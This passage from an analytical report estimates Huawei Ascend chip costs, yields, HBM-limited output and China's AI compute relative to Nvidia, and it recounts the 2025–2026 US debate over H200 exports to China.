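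Epoch's estimates of data-centre cost can't be used to work out chip prices. Its estimate of $8.4 billion for the VNET site comes to about $54,000 per 910C, far more than the chip, its share of the system and the building should cost together. The VNET site, Huawei's campus and Meta's Aiken site all come to about $38 million per megawatt, so Epoch appears to apply the same rate to Chinese and American sites.

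Electricity is a small part of the total cost. Running a CloudMatrix for a year takes about 6,400 MWh including overhead, which costs $360,000 at $56 per MWh. Its $8 million price, spread over the three-year operating period that ChinaTalk uses, comes to $2.7 million a year. In the middle case for the training run above, the hardware would account for $14 million and the electricity for $1.9 million.

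For a busy inference service, the cost of electricity is even smaller relative to revenue. Faisal reports that DeepSeek earned about 118 yuan per Ascend 950 card per hour during a two-hour period in December 2026. Even at 1.8 kW plus overhead, electricity for each card would cost less than 1 yuan an hour. At that rate, a 70,000-yuan card would earn back its price in 25 days, ignoring the cost of the rest of the system. However, those two hours may not represent a typical day.

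### Is China short of power?

Patel and colleagues write that China has "No Power Constraints, just Silicon Constraints". They point out that since 2011 China has added generating capacity equal to that of the entire US grid.

If each 910C uses 1.46 kW and each 950 uses 1.8 kW, all the chips that Epoch expects Huawei to make in 2026 would need about 3.3 GW, including cooling. China has added an average of at least 70 GW of generating capacity a year. Much of that is wind and solar, which produce well below their rated capacity. But even if the new plants averaged only a quarter of their rated output, the 2026 chips would use less than a fifth of the electricity from one year's new plants.

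Construction is also fast where land and power are plentiful. In November 2026, SemiAnalysis described a wind-powered campus in Inner Mongolia, planned for 800 MW, whose developer had built 120 MW within a year. Epoch AI cites a reported rack occupancy of only about 76% in the district around Huawei's Horinger campus. The empty racks suggest that buildings are not the bottleneck there, although some may be empty only until equipment or customers arrive.

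The claim is weaker in the east. Al Jazeera's *China’s secret weapon in AI race with US* reports that most Chinese data centres are still in or near large eastern cities, such as Beijing, Shanghai and Shenzhen, which have difficulty supplying enough power. Efficiency matters there because a site limited to 10 MW, including cooling, could run either 13 CloudMatrix systems with a combined peak of 3,900 PFLOPS or 53 NVL72s with a combined peak of 9,500 PFLOPS. Developers can move training to Inner Mongolia, but services that must respond quickly benefit from being near their users.

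Inefficient chips also need more building space, which costs more than their extra electricity. ChinaTalk puts the construction cost of a 400 MW data centre at $2.4 billion in China and $4 billion in the United States, or $6 million and $10 million per megawatt. Housing one CloudMatrix in China therefore costs $3.4 million to $4.4 million, depending on whether the 400 MW includes cooling. Housing a system with the same peak performance and the NVL72's efficiency there would cost less than half as much. Because construction is 40% cheaper in China, the building cost per peak operation for a CloudMatrix there is 1.4 times that for an NVL72 in the United States, rather than 2.3 times.

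If a local government halved the $56 electricity price, the operator of a CloudMatrix would save about $180,000 a year, equal to 7% of the yearly hardware cost. A subsidy of that size could influence where a company builds, but it would not pay for many more chips.

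## Estimating yields and chip output

Huawei's chip output depends on how many working logic dies and memory stacks it can get, and on how many of them still work after assembly. Yield is the share that works at each stage. Huawei's manufacturers don't publish Ascend yields, so analysts have to combine a simple formula with second-hand figures.

### From defects to die yield

A chipmaker prints many dies on a round silicon wafer, and small defects land on it more or less at random. If there are D defects per square centimetre on average, the share of dies of area A that have none is:

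yield = exp(−A × D)

Epoch AI illustrates this with the Kirin 9020, a Huawei phone chip with an area of 137 mm². If 70% of these chips work, the defect density is −ln(0.70) ÷ 1.37 = 0.26 per square centimetre. At that density, an 800 mm² die would have a yield of only 12%. Ascend dies fall between the two sizes:

| Defects per cm² | Kirin, 137 mm² | 950 die, 400 mm² | 910C die, 665 mm² | 800 mm² |
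|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 87% | 67% | 51% | 45% |
| 0.26 (Epoch's illustration) | 70% | 35% | 18% | 12% |
| 0.40 | 58% | 20% | 7% | 4% |

The 70% yield is an assumption and may be too high for the 950. SMIC, China's leading contract chipmaker, makes the 950's dies on its newer N+3 process. It can't buy the extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) machines that print very fine patterns in a single exposure, so it builds up each pattern with several exposures on older machines. TrendForce cites a Taiwanese newspaper's view that this probably lowers N+3's yield.

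Smaller dies also fit more closely on the wafer. A standard 300 mm wafer has room for about 80 whole dies for the 910C or 143 for the 950. At 0.26 defects per square centimetre, about 14 of the 910C dies and 50 of the 950 dies would be free of defects. Each package needs two, so one wafer supplies seven 910Cs or twenty-five 950s. A 950 does only two-thirds as much arithmetic as a 910C, but a wafer of 950s provides 2.4 times as much computing power in total, which is a good reason for Huawei to have made its newer chip slower.

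### Packaging and testing

Assembly causes further losses because one bad connection can ruin a package. If each of a 910C's ten parts (two logic dies and eight memory stacks) has a 98% chance of being attached correctly, 82% of packages work. Epoch assumes a packaging yield of 80%, which reduces a wafer's output to 5.7 Ascend 910Cs or 20 Ascend 950s.

These figures assume that Huawei tests its dies before assembly. If the 910C die yield were 18% and Huawei paired dies without testing them, both dies would work in only 3% of packages. After packaging losses, Huawei would use up about 320 memory stacks for each working chip, instead of 10.

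Tests also miss some faults. Suppose a test passes every good die but also 5% of the bad ones. At the 910C's 18% die yield, so many dies are bad that only 66% of packages would have two good dies, compared with 84% at the 950's 35% yield. Low die yield therefore also lowers packaging yield, and an analyst who combines a pessimistic die yield with an optimistic packaging yield may overestimate output.

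### Binning

The formula counts only perfect dies, but a die with a defect in one core can still be sold with that core switched off. Sorting chips by quality in this way is called binning.

The 950's published speeds show how Huawei does it. The versions with 1,034, 919 and 804 TFLOPS in FP8 are in the ratio 36 to 32 to 28. Since the 919-TFLOPS version of the 950PR has 32 cores, the others probably have 36 and 28, or 18 and 14 on each die. If the cores cover 60% of a die (an illustrative figure), binning has a large effect at 0.26 defects per square centimetre:

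| Working cores required per die | Share of dies that qualify |
|---|---|
| All 18 | 35% |
| At least 16 | 64% |
| At least 14 | 66% |

The same production line could therefore have a yield of 35% or 64%, depending on which version counts as a working chip. In this example, the 14-core version makes few extra defective dies usable. It may mainly be used for dies that work but run too slowly or use too much power, problems the formula doesn't include.

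According to Shan and Patel, Huawei bins both logic and memory because only a fraction of each meets its target specification, whereas Nvidia bins only logic. Huawei then pairs weaker memory with weaker logic, so that slow memory doesn't hold back a good die. The 950DT takes four memory stacks, so the 144 GB version needs 36 GB stacks and the 96 GB version can use 24 GB ones. Binning lets Huawei use parts it would otherwise discard, but it lowers the average performance of the chips sold. Counting every 950 at 1,034 TFLOPS would overstate the performance of a fleet of 28-core chips by 29%.

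### What the reported yields measure

Published yield percentages can refer to dies, packages, memory or chips that meet the full specification, and some are hypothetical. For example, ChinaTalk's *Dylan Breaks Huawei and Tariffs Right* includes a remark that SMIC could make millions of Ascends even with a "paltry 20%" yield, which readers could easily mistake for a measurement.

The most specific recent reports are about HBM3E, an advanced type of HBM, made by CXMT, China's largest memory maker. Popa (2026), in *CXMT to start AI memory production*, relays a Reuters report that 20% to 30% of CXMT's HBM3E output is usable, compared with about 70% at SK Hynix, the South Korean market leader. HardverFokusz.hu's *2026 végén indul a CXMT HBM3E tömeggyártása* (2026) ("CXMT's HBM3E mass production starts at the end of 2026") appears to split the figure into yields of about 30% for making the memory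 dies and 70% for stacking them, which multiply to about 21%.

| Product | Figure | Date | Source | What it measures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 910B, 910C | 80% | 2026 | Epoch AI | Packages that work (assumed) |
| 910C die | 18% | – | Calculated above | Dies without defects, at Epoch's illustrative defect density |
| 950 die | 35% | – | Calculated above | Dies without defects, at the same density |
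| 950 logic and memory | "only a fraction" | October 2026 | Shan and Patel | Parts that meet the target specification |
| CXMT HBM3E | 20–30% | October 2026 | Popa, from Reuters | Usable memory chips |

None of the Ascend figures is a measured die yield. Percentages quoted for the 910C in 2024 or 2025 are especially hard to interpret, because the dies in those chips may not have come from SMIC.

### Where the 910C's parts came from

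The 910C is a Chinese design, but its main components came from abroad. A letter from the US House Select Committee on China (2025) cites a teardown by the analysis firm TechInsights that found logic dies from TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes Nvidia's chips, and memory from Samsung and SK Hynix. Patel and colleagues report that every 910B and 910C examined by TechInsights, the US government and others had TSMC dies. These few samples suggest that most of the dies came from Taiwan, but they can't rule out SMIC dies in other chips.

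Huawei obtained about 2.9 million dies from TSMC through an intermediary, in breach of US export controls. Patel and colleagues say this is enough for 800,000 910Bs and 1.05 million 910Cs. Those totals require every die to survive packaging (800,000 + 2 × 1,050,000 = 2.9 million). At Epoch's packaging yield of 80%, the dies would make 640,000 910Bs and 840,000 910Cs.

That could cover everything Huawei shipped in 2024 and 2025. The Decoder reports SemiAnalysis' estimates of 507,000 Ascends in 2024 and 805,000 in 2025. Even if all the 2025 chips were 910Cs and the 2024 chips 910Bs, Huawei would have needed only about 2.6 million dies, including packaging losses. So we can infer almost nothing from past shipments about how many dies SMIC can make.

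The memory also came from a stockpile. In December 2024, the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) restricted HBM exports to China through *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls* (2024). By then, Chinese companies had accumulated about 13 million stacks. Wccftech puts Samsung's shipments to China at 11.4 million.

Dividing 13 million stacks by eight gives 1.6 million 910Cs, the number that Patel and colleagues use. Epoch assumes that Huawei received 80% of the stacks and lost 20% of its packages, which would reduce the total to about 1.0 million. It then works out what remained at the start of 2026:

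1. The stockpile held 13 million × 16 GB = 208 million GB, of which Huawei's 80% share was 166 million GB.
2. In late 2024 and 2025, Huawei made 300,000 910Bs with 64 GB each and 610,000 910Cs with 128 GB each. Including failed packages, they used 122 million GB.
3. The remaining 45 million GB is enough for 350,000 packages, of which 280,000 would work.

### Two ways to estimate output

An analyst can start from either logic wafers or memory. Every finished chip needs both, so the lower result sets the limit:

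chips = packaging yield × min(good logic dies ÷ 2, memory stacks ÷ stacks per chip)

The calculation has to be done separately for each type of chip. The old Samsung stacks suit the 910C but not the 950DT, so a surplus of one kind of memory can't make up for a shortage of the other.

Patel and colleagues expected SMIC to have capacity for nearly 50,000 advanced logic wafers a month in 2025. At 0.26 defects per square centimetre, making the 1.07 million 950s in Epoch's 2026 estimate would take about 53,000 wafers. If Huawei had no TSMC dies left, the 430,000 910Cs would take another 76,000. The total is about 10,700 wafers a month, or 21% of that capacity. At 0.40 defects per square centimetre, the share rises to 47%.

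Huawei's phone chips compete with Ascends for SMIC's capacity. Yicai Global's *Huawei Announces 100 Million Shipments for Products With its Kirin Chips* (2026) reports that Huawei has shipped more than 100 million Kirin-based products since 2023. If each had one chip of the Kirin 9020's size, made at a 70% yield, they used about 310,000 wafers, or roughly 9,000 a month over three years. Under these assumptions, SMIC could supply both phones and Ascends, though it has other customers. The House committee's letter cites a *Wall Street Journal* report from November 2025 that the Chinese government was rationing SMIC's capacity to put Huawei first, so capacity for logic chips was scarce too.

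SMIC may not account for the whole supply. According to The Decoder, SemiAnalysis expected Huawei's own factories to rival or exceed SMIC's capacity in 2026.

**Memory.** Epoch uses a SemiAnalysis estimate that CXMT devoted 5,000 wafers a month to HBM at the end of 2025 and will reach 30,000 a month at the end of 2026. Epoch allows five months from starting a wafer to finishing a chip, so chips completed in 2026 depend on wafers started between August 2025 and July 2026. If CXMT started 5,000 wafers a month through the end of 2025 and increased production steadily during 2026, it would start about 111,000 wafers in that period. Multiplying the 2026 year-end rate by 12 would give 360,000, overestimating the total by a factor of more than three.

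If each wafer holds enough dies for 65 eight-layer stacks and 20% of the stacks work, CXMT would make 1.44 million working stacks. Epoch assigns Huawei 75% of CXMT's output and all of the output from XMC, a smaller company that makes a tenth as much. That comes to 1.23 million stacks, enough for about 245,000 950DTs with four stacks each, after packaging losses. At a 30% memory yield, the figure is 368,000 chips. The 65 stacks per wafer is illustrative, but the lower result is close to Epoch's estimate of 240,000.

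Memory is therefore the tighter limit for the 950DT. *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025) also identified HBM as the bottleneck.

### Why estimates for 2025 differ fourfold

McGuire collected several estimates of 2025 output. Together with those from Epoch and SemiAnalysis, they run from 200,000 to 1.5 million:

| Estimate for 2025 | Origin | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
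| 200,000 | US Commerce Department, June 2025 | AI chips that China would make |
| 200,000–300,000 | SemiAnalysis, according to McGuire | Finished chips, limited by HBM |
| 300,000–400,000 | People familiar with Huawei's plans | Planned production |
| 800,000 | McGuire's high case | An assumption, double the planned figure |
| 800,000 | Epoch AI | Chips produced, including those with foreign parts |
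| 805,000 | SemiAnalysis, according to The Decoder | Projected shipments, including those with stockpiled TSMC dies |
| 1.5 million | SemiAnalysis, according to McGuire | Dies, not finished chips |

The highest figure, 1.5 million, counts dies rather than finished chips. Each 910C uses two dies, so if all of them went into 910Cs, they would make 750,000 packages, or 600,000 after packaging losses. The estimates of finished chips probably differ mainly in how they treat foreign parts. A chip with a TSMC die and Samsung memory should count toward an estimate of what Huawei can sell, but not toward an estimate of what China can make for itself.

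That doesn't fully explain the two SemiAnalysis figures for finished chips, which conflict unless the lower one leaves out some of the stockpiled memory. Sources also differ on what the 805,000 figure means. The Decoder calls it projected shipments, but Wccftech describes it as what Huawei could make if it had enough HBM.

About 800,000 is the better estimate of chips in use for 2025, because the stockpiles were large enough to support it. But it would be a poor starting point for forecasting domestic production, which has to continue after the stockpiles run out.

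### The 2026 estimate by part

Epoch's median estimate for 2026 is 1.5 million chips:

| Chip | Units | Memory | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 950PR | 750,000 | Probably not HBM | Huawei's reported shipping plan |
| 910C | 280,000 | Stockpiled HBM | Calculated from the stockpile |
| 910C | 150,000 | Stockpiled HBM, freed by smuggled HBM in 2025 | Speculative |
| 950DT | 240,000 | HBM from CXMT and XMC | Modelled from wafer capacity |
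| 950DT | 80,000 | Smuggled HBM | Speculative |

Half of Epoch's total is a company target rather than a figure calculated from supply. Epoch notes that the total matches a *Wall Street Journal* report that Huawei expected to ship 1.5 million Ascends, but this is weak confirmation if both depend on Huawei's plans.

The estimate also depends on Epoch's view that the 950PR doesn't use HBM, though Shan and Patel describe its memory as HBM. If it were ordinary HBM, 750,000 chips with 128 GB each would need 120 million GB, including packaging losses, which is 2.7 times what Epoch thinks remained in Huawei's HBM stockpile at the start of the year. Either Epoch is right about the memory, or Huawei has a much larger HBM supply than anyone has identified.

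Other forecasts for 2026 are harder to reconcile with the memory supply. Notebookcheck reports a limit of about a million 910Cs, which would need 10 million memory stacks, but Huawei had only about 2.8 million left. The House committee's letter cites a report that US officials had considered estimates of "a few million" 910Cs. Three million would need 30 million stacks, more than twice the original stockpile. McGuire forecasts one million chips in the median case and two million in the high case, half of them 910Cs.

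### Checking 2026 against the latest news

Reports from late 2026 support the view that memory is scarce. Huawei acknowledged in September that supply couldn't keep up with demand (Peddie, 2026, *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again*). Popa reports that Huawei and three other Chinese chip designers raised prices by 20% to 50% that month as memory costs rose.

The news about CXMT casts doubt on the 240,000 950DTs with domestic HBM. HardverFokusz.hu puts the start of CXMT's HBM3E "risk production" (small batches made before a process is fully proven) in August. With Epoch's five-month lag, even those wafers would not become finished Ascends until January 2027. In late October, CXMT expected to begin limited production within two months, and Tom's Hardware's *CXMT reportedly begins risk production of HBM3E memory* puts mass production in 2027.

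The 950DT can also use the older HBM3, so domestic memory of that type could have arrived earlier. But *China's memory giants have a record year* (Downing, 2026) reported on 25 November that no Chinese company was yet making HBM in volume, and that Huawei was shipping its own HBM without naming the source. A cluster of 950DTs began operating in November, and their memory could come from small domestic batches or from abroad.

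New US rules that took effect on 19 November should have little impact on 2026 output. BIS (2026) says they are meant to stop companies from getting around chip controls by using data centres in other countries. The part that matters more for Huawei's production covers packaging firms and foundries, which make chips for other companies. Both were already subject to extra checks under an earlier BIS rule. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), foundries and packaging firms now have fewer ways to show that an advanced chip from an unapproved designer isn't a restricted data-centre chip.

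This makes another large supply of TSMC dies less likely, but it doesn't affect dies already in China or those that SMIC makes. The new data-centre control doesn't cover HBM sold separately, which the 2024 rules already restrict.

An analyst can allow for the doubtful parts of the 2026 estimate by removing them:

| Case | Ascend chips in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Epoch's median | 1.50 million |
| Without the chips that depend on smuggled HBM | 1.27 million |
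| Without the 950DTs that use domestic HBM | 1.26 million |
| Without either | 1.03 million |

All four cases assume that Huawei meets its target of 750,000 950PRs. In the lowest case, the 950PR makes up 73% of the total, so a shortfall would matter more than any of the uncertainty about HBM.

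## Estimating China's AI compute

To turn a chip count into total compute, an analyst multiplies the number of chips of each type by that type's performance. Epoch AI's median estimate for 2026 has 1.07 million Ascend 950s, at 0.505 H100-equivalents each, and 430,000 910Cs, at about 0.79:

1,070,000 × 0.505 + 430,000 × 0.79 = 540,000 + 340,000 = 880,000 H100-equivalents

Epoch estimates Nvidia's 2026 output at about 23 million H100-equivalents, which puts Huawei's output at 3.8% of Nvidia's. *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) summarizes the same estimate as Huawei making a quarter as many chips as Nvidia, each with a seventh of the performance.

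The choice of peak figures for the Ascend chips has little effect on the estimate. Using 0.76 for the 910C lowers it by only 13,000 H100-equivalents, and using figures for the slower 950s in Huawei's current systems lowers it by between 44,000 and 106,000.

The Nvidia total is more sensitive to the mix of chips. Its 23 million H100-equivalents come from 5.9 million chips, an average of 3.9 per chip. A Blackwell equals about 2.4 H100s, and a Rubin about 8.8 if it runs half as fast in FP8 as in FP4. The average therefore implies that about a quarter of Nvidia's 2026 chips are Rubins. If Nvidia shipped only Blackwells, its total would be about 14 million H100-equivalents and Huawei's share would be 6%.

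### Counting memory bandwidth instead

A second total, in memory bandwidth, is more useful for decode. An H100 has 3.35 TB/s.

| Chip | Units | Arithmetic, H100-equivalents | Bandwidth per chip, TB/s | Bandwidth, H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 950PR | 750,000 | 379,000 | 1.6 | 358,000 |
| 950DT | 320,000 | 162,000 | 4.0 | 382,000 |
| 910C | 430,000 | 340,000 | 3.2 | 411,000 |
| Total | 1.5 million | 880,000 | – | 1.15 million |

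Epoch AI gives a much lower bandwidth figure for 2026, 0.3 million H100-equivalents, which covers only the 240,000 950DTs with Chinese-made HBM (240,000 × 4 TB/s ÷ 3.35 TB/s = 287,000). Epoch says Nvidia ships 71 times as much bandwidth, which implies about 20 million H100-equivalents. Huawei's bandwidth is 1.4% of Nvidia's on this count and 5.7% when all its chips are included.

Huawei therefore does better on bandwidth than on arithmetic, but its bandwidth total is less certain. Excluding chips that depend on smuggled memory or new Chinese HBM cuts the arithmetic total by 32% and the bandwidth total by 46%.

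### From peak to effective compute

The totals so far assume that every chip runs at its peak. A more useful unit is the working H100, the amount of work an H100 does in a well-run cluster. Converting peak totals to this unit requires separate discounts for training and inference.

For training, the discount is the ratio of the Ascend's utilization to the H100's, multiplied by the same ratio for availability. For inference, measured throughput already includes utilization. In Huawei's tests with DeepSeek-R1, a 910C had about 0.90 times the throughput of an H100. No similar test exists for the 950, but scaling the 910C's prefill speed by 8-bit arithmetic performance and its decode speed by memory bandwidth gives rough estimates of 0.52 of an H100 for the 950PR and 0.74 for the 950DT, on a request with 4,096 input tokens and 1,024 output tokens. At these rates, the 2026 chips would do the inference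 work of 1.02 million H100s, or 1.16 H100s for each H100-equivalent of peak performance.

| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ascends made in 2026 | 1.03 million | 1.5 million | 2.0 million |
| Peak, H100-equivalents | 600,000 | 880,000 | 1.17 million |
| Training utilization relative to an H100 | 0.43 | 0.80 | 0.91 |
| Training availability relative to an H100 | 0.79 | 0.95 | 1.00 |
| Inference work per H100-equivalent of peak | 0.76 | 0.96 | 1.16 |
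| Result if all the chips train, working H100s | 200,000 | 670,000 | 1.06 million |
| Result if all the chips serve, working H100s | 460,000 | 840,000 | 1.36 million |

The last two rows are alternatives, because a chip can't train and serve at the same time. The inputs come from the following evidence:

- **Chips made.** The low case leaves out the chips with doubtful memory supply. The high case takes two million from McGuire's high forecast and keeps Epoch's mix of chips, though Huawei has no known source of memory for that many.
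- **Training utilization.** The low case compares 15% on poorly tuned Ascend software with 35% on Nvidia chips. The middle case compares 20%, from the recalculated Pangu Ultra MoE run, with 25%, from small tests on H100s. The high case uses the ratio that He and colleagues found on two chips of each type.
- **Training availability.** These values are assumptions: 75%, 90% and 95% for Ascend clusters, against 95% for Nvidia ones.
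- **Inference work.** The high case uses Huawei's own tests, on software that its engineers tuned. The low case uses the unconfirmed claim that a 910C delivers 60% of an H100's performance (0.60 ÷ 0.79 = 0.76). The middle case is halfway between them.

Changing one input at a time, with the others at their middle values, shows which matters most:

| Input changed | Training, working H100s | Inference, working H100s |
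|---|---|---|
| Chips made | 460,000–890,000 | 580,000–1.12 million |
| Training utilization | 360,000–760,000 | – |
| Training availability | 560,000–700,000 | – |
| Inference work per H100-equivalent | – | 670,000–1.02 million |

Chip output has the widest range for both kinds of work. But in training, poor software could lower the result more than any chip shortage in these cases.

The training estimate also depends on the mix of chips, because Huawei may sell few 950PRs for training. Excluding them lowers the middle estimate from 670,000 to 380,000. The estimate would fall further if Nvidia's customers trained in FP8, which the 910C does not support.

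The number of chips made in 2026 should become clearer as shipment data arrives. TechNode's *Nvidia’s China AI-chip share falls to 34% as Huawei reaches 28%* (2026) reports that Huawei shipped 572,000 accelerators in the first half of the year, according to the market research firm IDC. To reach 1.5 million, Huawei would have to ship 928,000 in the second half, 62% more than in the first. If it only matched the first half, the total would be 1.14 million, closer to the low case than the middle one.

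Dividing the middle results by Nvidia's 23 million gives 2.9% for training and 3.7% for inference. The inference share is probably too high, because 23 million understates how much inference Nvidia's chips can do. In SGLang's tests, a GB200-generation chip decoded about six times as fast as an H100, although its peak performance is about 2.4 times as high.

### Comparing the estimate with an earlier forecast

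McGuire's forecast, which the Council on Foreign Relations published in December 2025, also has Huawei producing about 4% of Nvidia's compute in 2026. That was his high case, between 5% in 2025 and 2% in 2027. The match with Epoch's 3.8% is partly a coincidence, because the two estimates differ in almost every input:

| 2026 | McGuire, median case | McGuire, high case | Epoch AI |
|---|---|---|---|
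| Huawei chips | 1.0 million | 2.0 million | 1.5 million |
| Share that are 910Cs | 50% | 50% | 29% |
| Huawei total, H100-equivalents | 0.65 million | 1.30 million | 0.88 million |
| Nvidia chips | 6.75 million | 6.75 million | 5.9 million |
| Nvidia total, H100-equivalents | About 33 million | About 33 million | 23 million |
| Huawei's share | 2.0% | 3.9% | 3.8% |

McGuire doesn't state totals in H100-equivalents. The Huawei totals calculated for him here use the same per-chip values as Epoch's, and the Nvidia total is calculated from his statement that three million H200s would be about 9% of Nvidia's output.

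McGuire assumed that Nvidia's production would grow by 50% in 2026, which gives 14% more chips than Epoch later estimated. Epoch's estimate of the number of Huawei chips falls between McGuire's two cases.

**Chip mix.** A forecast with a larger share of 910Cs has a higher compute total for the same number of chips. With Epoch's mix, McGuire's two million chips would come to 1.17 million H100-equivalents instead of 1.30 million. Both sources also have a figure of 800,000 chips for 2025, but McGuire's high case assumes they are all 910Cs, while Epoch's production includes 910Bs, which have about half the 910C's peak performance.

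McGuire converts chips to H100 equivalents using TPP, which multiplies a chip's speed by the bit length of the number format, while Epoch compares FP8 speeds. The two methods agree for a chip whose speed doubles each time the bit length halves. Nvidia's B300 is an exception because Nvidia raised its FP4 speed by half. It is worth 54,000 ÷ 15,824 = 3.4 H100s by TPP, but about 2.4 by FP8 speed, if its FP8 speed matches the B200's. This helps explain why McGuire's Nvidia total is so much higher than Epoch's.

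Mixing the two sources would change the ratio considerably. Epoch's Huawei total divided by McGuire's Nvidia total is 2.7%, while McGuire's high Huawei total divided by Epoch's Nvidia total is 5.6%.

For 2027, McGuire assumed that Huawei would make up to four million Ascend chips, all of them 950s. Huawei has since brought the first Ascend 960 forward to early 2027. If half of the four million were 960s with twice the 950's performance, the share would rise from 2% to 3%. Somala and Bye report that Huawei's updated roadmap targets a sevenfold gain over two generations, but much of that gain comes from low-precision formats, so it may not carry over to training.

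Memory could limit output more than any of these forecasts suggest. Epoch AI calculates that with Chinese-made HBM alone, Huawei would produce about a million H100-equivalents a year by 2028, or 1% of Nvidia's output.

### From Huawei's output to China's stock

A year of Huawei's production differs from the compute that China can use. Older chips are still running, other companies supply chips too, and some of the year's output hasn't reached a data centre yet. A partial count of the stock at the end of 2026 looks like this:

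| Source of compute | Units | Peak, H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| Ascends made from 2024 to 2026 | 2.8 million | 1.6 million |
| Chips from four other Chinese companies, first half of 2026 | About 380,000 | About 100,000 |
| Nvidia shipments, first halves of 2025 and 2026 | 1.9 million | 0.3–1.9 million |
| Partial total | – | 2.0–3.6 million |

The Ascend row uses the performance of the fastest 910B, 0.40 H100-equivalents, for every 2024 chip, and an assumed 610,000 910Cs among the 2025 chips. The four other companies are Alibaba's chip unit T-Head, Cambricon, Baidu's Kunlunxin and Hygon, which together had 19% of shipments in the first half of 2026. McGuire puts Cambricon's best chip at 80% of an A100, or about 0.25 H100-equivalents, and the table uses 0.25 as an assumed value for all four companies' chips.

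The Nvidia row has the widest range because the chip types are unknown. According to 凤凰网's *英伟达中国数据中心AI芯片市场份额降至34% 出货量同比降44%* (2026) ("Nvidia's share of China's data-centre AI chip market falls to 34%, shipments down 44%"), IDC doesn't say which products it counted, or whether they include the B200 and B300. The low figure is based on every chip being an H20, and the high figure on every chip being an H200. If the count includes Blackwell chips such as the B200 and B300, the high figure should be higher.

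Several adjustments remain:

- **Missing Nvidia chips.** The count omits the second halves of 2025 and 2026 and everything sold before 2025, including the A800s and H800s that Chinese companies bought.
- **Smuggled chips.** Axios' *What to know about Nvidia's Chinese competitors* cites a report that Blackwells had already reached China by December 2025. Smuggled memory is a separate matter, because Huawei builds it into Ascends that the first row already counts.
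- **Undelivered chips.** If a chip takes three months to go from the factory to a working cluster, and Huawei's production were even through the year, about 220,000 H100-equivalents from late 2026 would not yet be running.
- **Retired chips.** Few Ascends from 2024 are likely to be out of use already, but operators may have replaced many older Nvidia chips.
- **Rented chips.** Chinese companies also use Nvidia chips in other countries. These belong in an estimate of what Chinese developers can use, but not in one of what is inside China. As of December 2025, US rules let Chinese companies rent such chips but not own them, according to McGuire. The rules that took effect in November 2026 aim to restrict this route.

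Even the top of the partial range, 3.6 million H100-equivalents, is less than a sixth of what Epoch expects Nvidia to make in 2026 alone. An older Epoch estimate from June 2025, cited by the House Select Committee on China, gives the United States roughly 75% of the world's AI computing power, which leaves about 25% for China and all other countries combined.

### Does Huawei outsell Nvidia in China?

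In September 2026, Xu said that Ascend chips were already outselling Nvidia's in China, according to ServerNews' *Глава Huawei* (2026) ("The head of Huawei"). Huawei based this claim on its own data and acknowledged that Nvidia's share was hard to measure.

IDC's figures for the first half of the year don't support the claim. Nvidia shipped 678,000 accelerators in China, 19% more than Huawei's 572,000. But the trend favours Huawei, since a year earlier Nvidia had shipped about 1.2 million and Huawei just over 300,000. If Huawei ships 928,000 in the second half, as Epoch's estimate requires, Nvidia would have to ship 37% more than in the first half to match it. Xu could therefore have been right about the months just before he spoke, or may turn out to be right about the full year.

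The company that ships more chips does not necessarily supply more compute. At Epoch's average of 0.59 H100-equivalents per Ascend, Huawei's first-half shipments equal about 340,000 H100s. Nvidia's equal 100,000 if they were all H20s and 680,000 if they were all H200s, so Huawei supplied between half and about three times as much compute as Nvidia.

*China's AI chip share tops 50%, but Nvidia still rules frontier training* (Li, 2026) similarly distinguishes sales from use. Chinese companies can buy mostly domestic chips, as they now do according to the headline, and still train their best models on Nvidia's.

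### The H200 decision

On 8 December 2025, President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to China, with the US government taking 25% of the sales. Bloomberg's *Trump’s Nvidia H200 Reprieve Spurred by Huawei’s AI Gains* (2025) cited a person familiar with the deliberations who said Trump saw less security risk because Huawei already offered systems with comparable performance. Officials had considered options ranging from selling China no AI chips to flooding its market with everything Nvidia made.

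Their judgement reportedly relied on a finding that a CloudMatrix 384 performed as well as an NVL72. According to Tom's Hardware, it also relied on a finding that Huawei could make "a few million" 910Cs in 2026, which the outlet compared with a reported Huawei plan to make 600,000.

Another argument for selling the chips was commercial. According to Transport Topics' *China Turns Away Nvidia H200 Despite US Export Approval*, David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, said that selling "lagging" chips would take market share from Huawei. If Chinese developers kept using Nvidia's hardware, Huawei would have less revenue and fewer users to help improve its software.

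John Moolenaar, chairman of the House Select Committee on China, replied in a letter to the Commerce Secretary on 12 December. He accepted that the CloudMatrix beats the NVL72 as a single system, but pointed out that it needs more than five times as many chips. He argued that total compute matters most in AI development, and that China was far behind on that measure. He also doubted that China could make the 910C at scale, because the chips examined so far had Taiwanese logic and South Korean memory.

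The arithmetic supports Moolenaar on aggregate compute. Even if the officials had been right about production, three million 910Cs would equal 2.4 million H100-equivalents, or about 10% of Nvidia's 2026 output. The system comparison was accurate for peak performance but didn't show how many such systems Huawei could build.

McGuire considered a case in which Nvidia sold China three million H200s in 2026. An H200 has the same peak performance as an H100, so the sales would have added three million H100-equivalents, 3.4 times Epoch's estimate of Huawei's total output that year. McGuire expected that China could not make that much compute by itself until 2028 or 2029.

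The two sides disagreed most about whether H200s would replace Ascends or add to them. Sacks's argument depends on Chinese customers buying H200s instead of Ascends, but ServerNews reports that Xu admitted Huawei can't make enough chips even for the Chinese market. While that shortage lasts, a company that buys an H200 frees an Ascend for another customer, and China's total compute rises by nearly the H200's full computing power. H200 sales would affect Huawei later, if supply caught up and developers had stayed with Nvidia's software.

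### What happened to the H200 in 2026

Most of the sales never took place:

- **December 2025.** Four days after the announcement, Sacks said that China was rejecting the chips because it wanted semiconductor independence. Beijing had not yet announced a position. Transport Topics' *Nvidia Wins Approval to Sell H200 Chips to China* cites a report that regulators were considering a system in which buyers would explain why Chinese chips didn't meet their needs.
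- **January.** The US government formally approved limited sales on 13 January. Buyers had to show a non-military use, and an outside laboratory had to test the chips, according to The Express Tribune (2026). Later that month, China appeared to soften its position during a visit by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang. HotHardware's *China Shifts Stance On NVIDIA H200 Chip Imports During CEO's Visit* cites a source who said that approved customers still hadn't placed orders, because the licences were too restrictive.
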